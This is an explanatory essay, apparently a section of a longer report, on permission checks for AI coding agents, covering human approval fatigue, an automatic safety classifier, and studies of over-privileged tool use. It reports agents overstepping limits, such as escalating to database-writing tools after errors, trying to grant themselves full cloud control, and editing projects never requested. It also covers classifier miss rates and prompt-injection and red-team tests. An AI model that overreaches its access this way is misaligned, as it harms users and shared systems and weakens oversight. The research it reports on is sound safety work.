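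Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, a third said they had become less careful over time and a fifth approved requests by default. One interviewee said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Still, 77 percent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These answers are self-reported and may make respondents seem more careful than they are.

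### The test with 1,053 testers

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the organisers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

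The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that a tester had approved. It let through only six that a tester stopped.

The testers caught those six out of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5 percent, compared with about 15 percent of the commands it blocked. The testers and the classifier seem to have found the same commands difficult. Having both review every command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

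People stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would explain only a small part of the misses, because people missed about 83 percent of the commands when they were fresh.

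Anthropic makes the classifier and gains if customers leave its agent running for longer, so it had an interest in the outcome. The setting was also artificial. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, so they were probably less careful than they would be at work, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful.

A reviewer could stop every dangerous command by refusing everything, so false alarms matter too. When Anthropic ran an earlier version of the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones, so the classifier's advantage doesn't come from blocking everything.

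### When people catch more

People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

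One group was asked to approve every action. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the person for approval. People in the third group first wrote four standing rules, one each for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or have the assistant ask.

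| Who decided | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, then the person for the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person's own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who were asked to approve every action stopped more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers did. They had only 18 decisions to make, and each prompt described the action in plain language instead of showing a command. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, which makes them easier to notice than one bad command in a long session. But some were so mild that refusing them hardly mattered, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people in this group allowed.

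Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people more careful. In the second group, 7 of the 10 remaining prompts were for unrequested actions, yet people still approved almost half of them. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so fewer prompts might still help over a full working day.

The standing rules worked less well than hoped, largely because people seldom used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The evidence for this group is weaker than for the other two because Yan recruited some of its members separately at the end instead of assigning everyone at random.

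### An option that draws from both sides

Automatic review lies between approving each action and switching the checks off, so it can replace either. In its account of how it built auto mode, Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for someone who had been bypassing the checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who had been reviewing every action carefully.

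The next table illustrates this with rough numbers. The 86 comes from Anthropic's testers, but the careful reviewer, who stops 95 of 100 dangerous actions, is hypothetical.

| Earlier practice | Dangerous actions let through, of 100 | With automatic review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks switched off | 100 | 17 | −83 |
| Approving out of habit | 86 | 17 | −69 |
| Careful review | 5 | 17 | +12 |

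If every agent attempts the same number of dangerous actions, about seven careful reviewers would have to switch to automatic review to cancel the benefit of switching one person who used to bypass the checks. But the 17 percent miss rate is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 percent. At 30 percent, three careful reviewers would be enough.

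Automatic review has attracted both customers who were drawn to bypass mode and customers who managed permissions by hand. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use it. At Gusto, which makes business software, one engineer had wanted the speed of bypass mode without its dangers. At Garner Health, a health technology company, staff had been maintaining lists of approved commands by hand. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the product, so they show that both kinds of user exist but not how common each is.

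Some of the new use adds to earlier use rather than replacing it. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, considered skipping permissions too dangerous, and its engineers hated approving every step. One of them now runs three or four sessions at once and has left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. "Only auto mode enables this kind of workload," he said. Across all use of Claude Code, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

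Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, so someone who switches to auto mode gets both a different reviewer and a more independent agent.

### How much extra activity would cancel the gain

Anthropic compared serious harm under manual approval and automatic review in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting records from a live database, and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm graded 7 or higher that nobody had explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the automatically reviewed ones.

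At these rates, 1,000 flagged sessions would include 63 harmful ones under manual approval and 24 under automatic review. Activity would have to grow to about 2.6 times its earlier level before automatic review produced as many harmful sessions as manual approval had. This assumes that Anthropic's systems flag the same share of sessions in both modes.

Reported growth is far smaller. Anthropic says auto mode users at its Team and Enterprise customers submit about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes). If sessions also rose by 25 percent, the 1,000 flagged sessions would become 1,250, and 30 of them would be harmful, still less than half of 63. But the people who adopted auto mode may already have been the busiest programmers, and pull requests don't measure how many sessions people start.

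Anthropic doesn't give its flagging rates, which could change the answer much more. If its systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 2 percent of automatic ones, perhaps because an action the classifier blocks is itself a reason to flag a session, serious harm would appear in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 48 of every 100,000 automatic ones. Activity would then have to grow by only about a third to cancel the gain.

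People also choose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is risky. The Gusto engineer who had wanted the pace of bypass mode switches from auto mode to manual approval when he works on live systems, where a mistake is more likely to reach 7 on Anthropic's scale. If many users do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if people reviewed them well. The manual group probably also includes many people whose broad standing rules let most actions run without a prompt, so the 6.3 percent isn't the rate for someone who reads every request.

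The comparison leaves out sessions in bypass mode. If these cause more harm than manual sessions, moving them to automatic review would raise the break-even point above 2.6. But they may cause less harm, because some users follow Anthropic's advice and bypass the checks only where the agent can't reach anything valuable.

The change of default makes it possible to avoid some of this self-selection. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. Anthropic could compare how total harm changed in the two groups, counting every session regardless of mode. This difference-in-differences study would depend on the same assumption as the one of Chicago's Tasers.

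### What agents do with the access they have

So far a person has made the decisions, but an agent with permission to use several tools also has to choose among them. The principle of least privilege says that a program should use no more access than its task needs. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated tasks to test whether agents follow this principle. Each task could be done with any of six tools, three ordinary and three more powerful. For instance, to change an employee's manager, an agent could use the normal personnel system or bypass that system's checks by writing directly to the company's database.

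In more than 30 percent of their tasks, six of the 11 models used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10 percent. None of these models is among the newest now, so the rates may be out of date.

The agents mostly turned to powerful tools after ordinary ones failed. The researchers made the ordinary tools return temporary errors unrelated to access, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool too early in 53 tasks, and in 48 of them it had first tried an ordinary tool and got an error. In the earlier cost model, the decision-maker turns to a harsher option when the mild one stops working well, and these agents behaved in much the same way. They also faced no consequences if the extra access led to damage, which makes this a case of moral hazard.

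Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't fix the problem. Yang and colleagues applied one such training method to two small models. Both became far more likely to refuse, but early use of powerful tools fell only from 69 to 63 percent in one and rose from 50 to 61 percent in the other. An agent can evidently learn to refuse malicious requests without learning to use less powerful tools for legitimate ones.

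Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried a simpler method on the same tasks, labelling each tool with the kind of access it gave and a cost from 1 to 10. They also told some agents to use the least access necessary and to retry ordinary tools after a failure. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large Chinese model.

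| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one after trying all the ordinary tools | Finished with ordinary tools only | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% | 5.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% | 7.0% |
| Both | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% | 9.6% |

Labels alone halved early use of powerful tools, but mostly by delaying it. The agent tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then used the powerful one, although a second try with any ordinary tool would have worked. The first column alone therefore makes the labels look much more effective than they were. The instruction had a larger effect, much as retraining seems to have changed how Chicago's officers used the same Tasers. With both the labels and the instruction, the agent still used a powerful tool in 39 percent of the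 tasks.

Restraint can also leave tasks unfinished. When it received nothing extra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool in only 8 percent of tasks, but it finished only 20 percent of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Some users would prefer that to an agent that uses powerful tools to get past errors, while others would find it maddening and give the agent broader permissions.

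These tests exaggerate the problem in one respect, because the ordinary tools always worked on the second try, while in real work an ordinary tool sometimes can't do the job. But agents overreach in real work too. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing records, Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account, and auto mode blocked the attempt. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it also changed others, which its permissions allowed.

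### Granting permission by reversibility and reach

How much checking an action deserves seems to depend mostly on whether someone can undo it and how far its effects spread. Anthropic's scale for grading harm combines the two. It gives 0 to a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, and 10 to irreversible harm to a whole company. Similarly, almost all the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey were more willing to grant read-only access, and about four-fifths were more willing when the access had clear limits. The next table bases a possible set of permissions on these two features.

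| | Affects only the user's project | Affects other people or shared systems |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Edit a file under version control: no approval | Propose a change that colleagues will check: automatic review |
| Hard to undo | Delete work that has no other copy: save a copy first, or ask | Delete live customer data: automatic review, then a person |

The evidence supports letting the agent take actions in the top left cell without asking, because prompts there prevent little harm and use up attention that people need elsewhere. In the bottom left cell, the agent can often make the action reversible by saving a copy before it deletes anything, which is more reliable than hoping that a person will notice the danger.

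People's attention matters most in the bottom right cell, but a bare prompt isn't enough, given how much the testers missed even when they were fresh. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether the user can undo an action and how. Naming the exact thing at risk should help too, because people can misjudge what they are agreeing to when a prompt is vague. Anthropic's classifier most often made a similar mistake. It detected a dangerous action but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it, for example by treating "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history.

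This arrangement concentrates the effort of approval where harm would be greatest, as tiered cyber access does for whole organisations. Prompting users before every action makes safe work as tiresome as dangerous work, and many respond by switching off the checks on both.

Reversibility can be hard to judge, though. Reading a file changes nothing, but nobody can take back its contents once the agent has sent them to an outsider. Until a software release happens, a programmer can easily undo an edit to the instructions for it. Permissions therefore have to account for what an action makes possible later. Claude Code's classifier does some of this when the agent saves or shares a change, by checking whether the changed code would send secrets elsewhere once it ran.

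### Where the comparison with weapons fails

A rise in total use is a warning sign with Tasers, because a police force that buys them doesn't want officers to use force more often. But a company that adopts automatic review usually wants its agents to do more, and most of the additional actions are ordinary, useful work. For agents, the number of serious harmful actions and the value of the work done are therefore better measures than total use.

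Unlike a Taser, an AI agent makes some decisions itself, so someone who gives it broad permission is relying on its judgement as well as her own. That judgement changes whenever the developer releases a new model, so the same permission could become safer or more dangerous even if the user's settings stay the same.

Deterrence, the main argument for low-yield nuclear weapons, mostly has no counterpart here, because a routine bug fix involves no opponent. An agent does face an opponent when an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test such attacks, 720 times against each model. None succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode, and only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the checks bypassed. The models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so the classifier could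 add little protection. Automatic review made a larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, cutting the success rate from 19 percent to 6 percent.

The person who loosens an agent's permissions often bears some of the harm, since the agent may delete her own files. That gives her a reason to be careful that a leader who orders a drone strike from a distance may lack. The reason is weaker when the agent works on shared systems, where colleagues and customers can lose more than she does.

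A classifier's mistakes are also less independent than people's. Two police officers who misjudge a situation usually do so for their own reasons, but a classifier that misjudges one kind of command may do so for everyone who uses it. The developer can correct such an error for every user with one update. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with invented cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. But an error can recur in thousands of sessions a day until someone finds it, and the people watching those sessions have largely stopped reading the commands.
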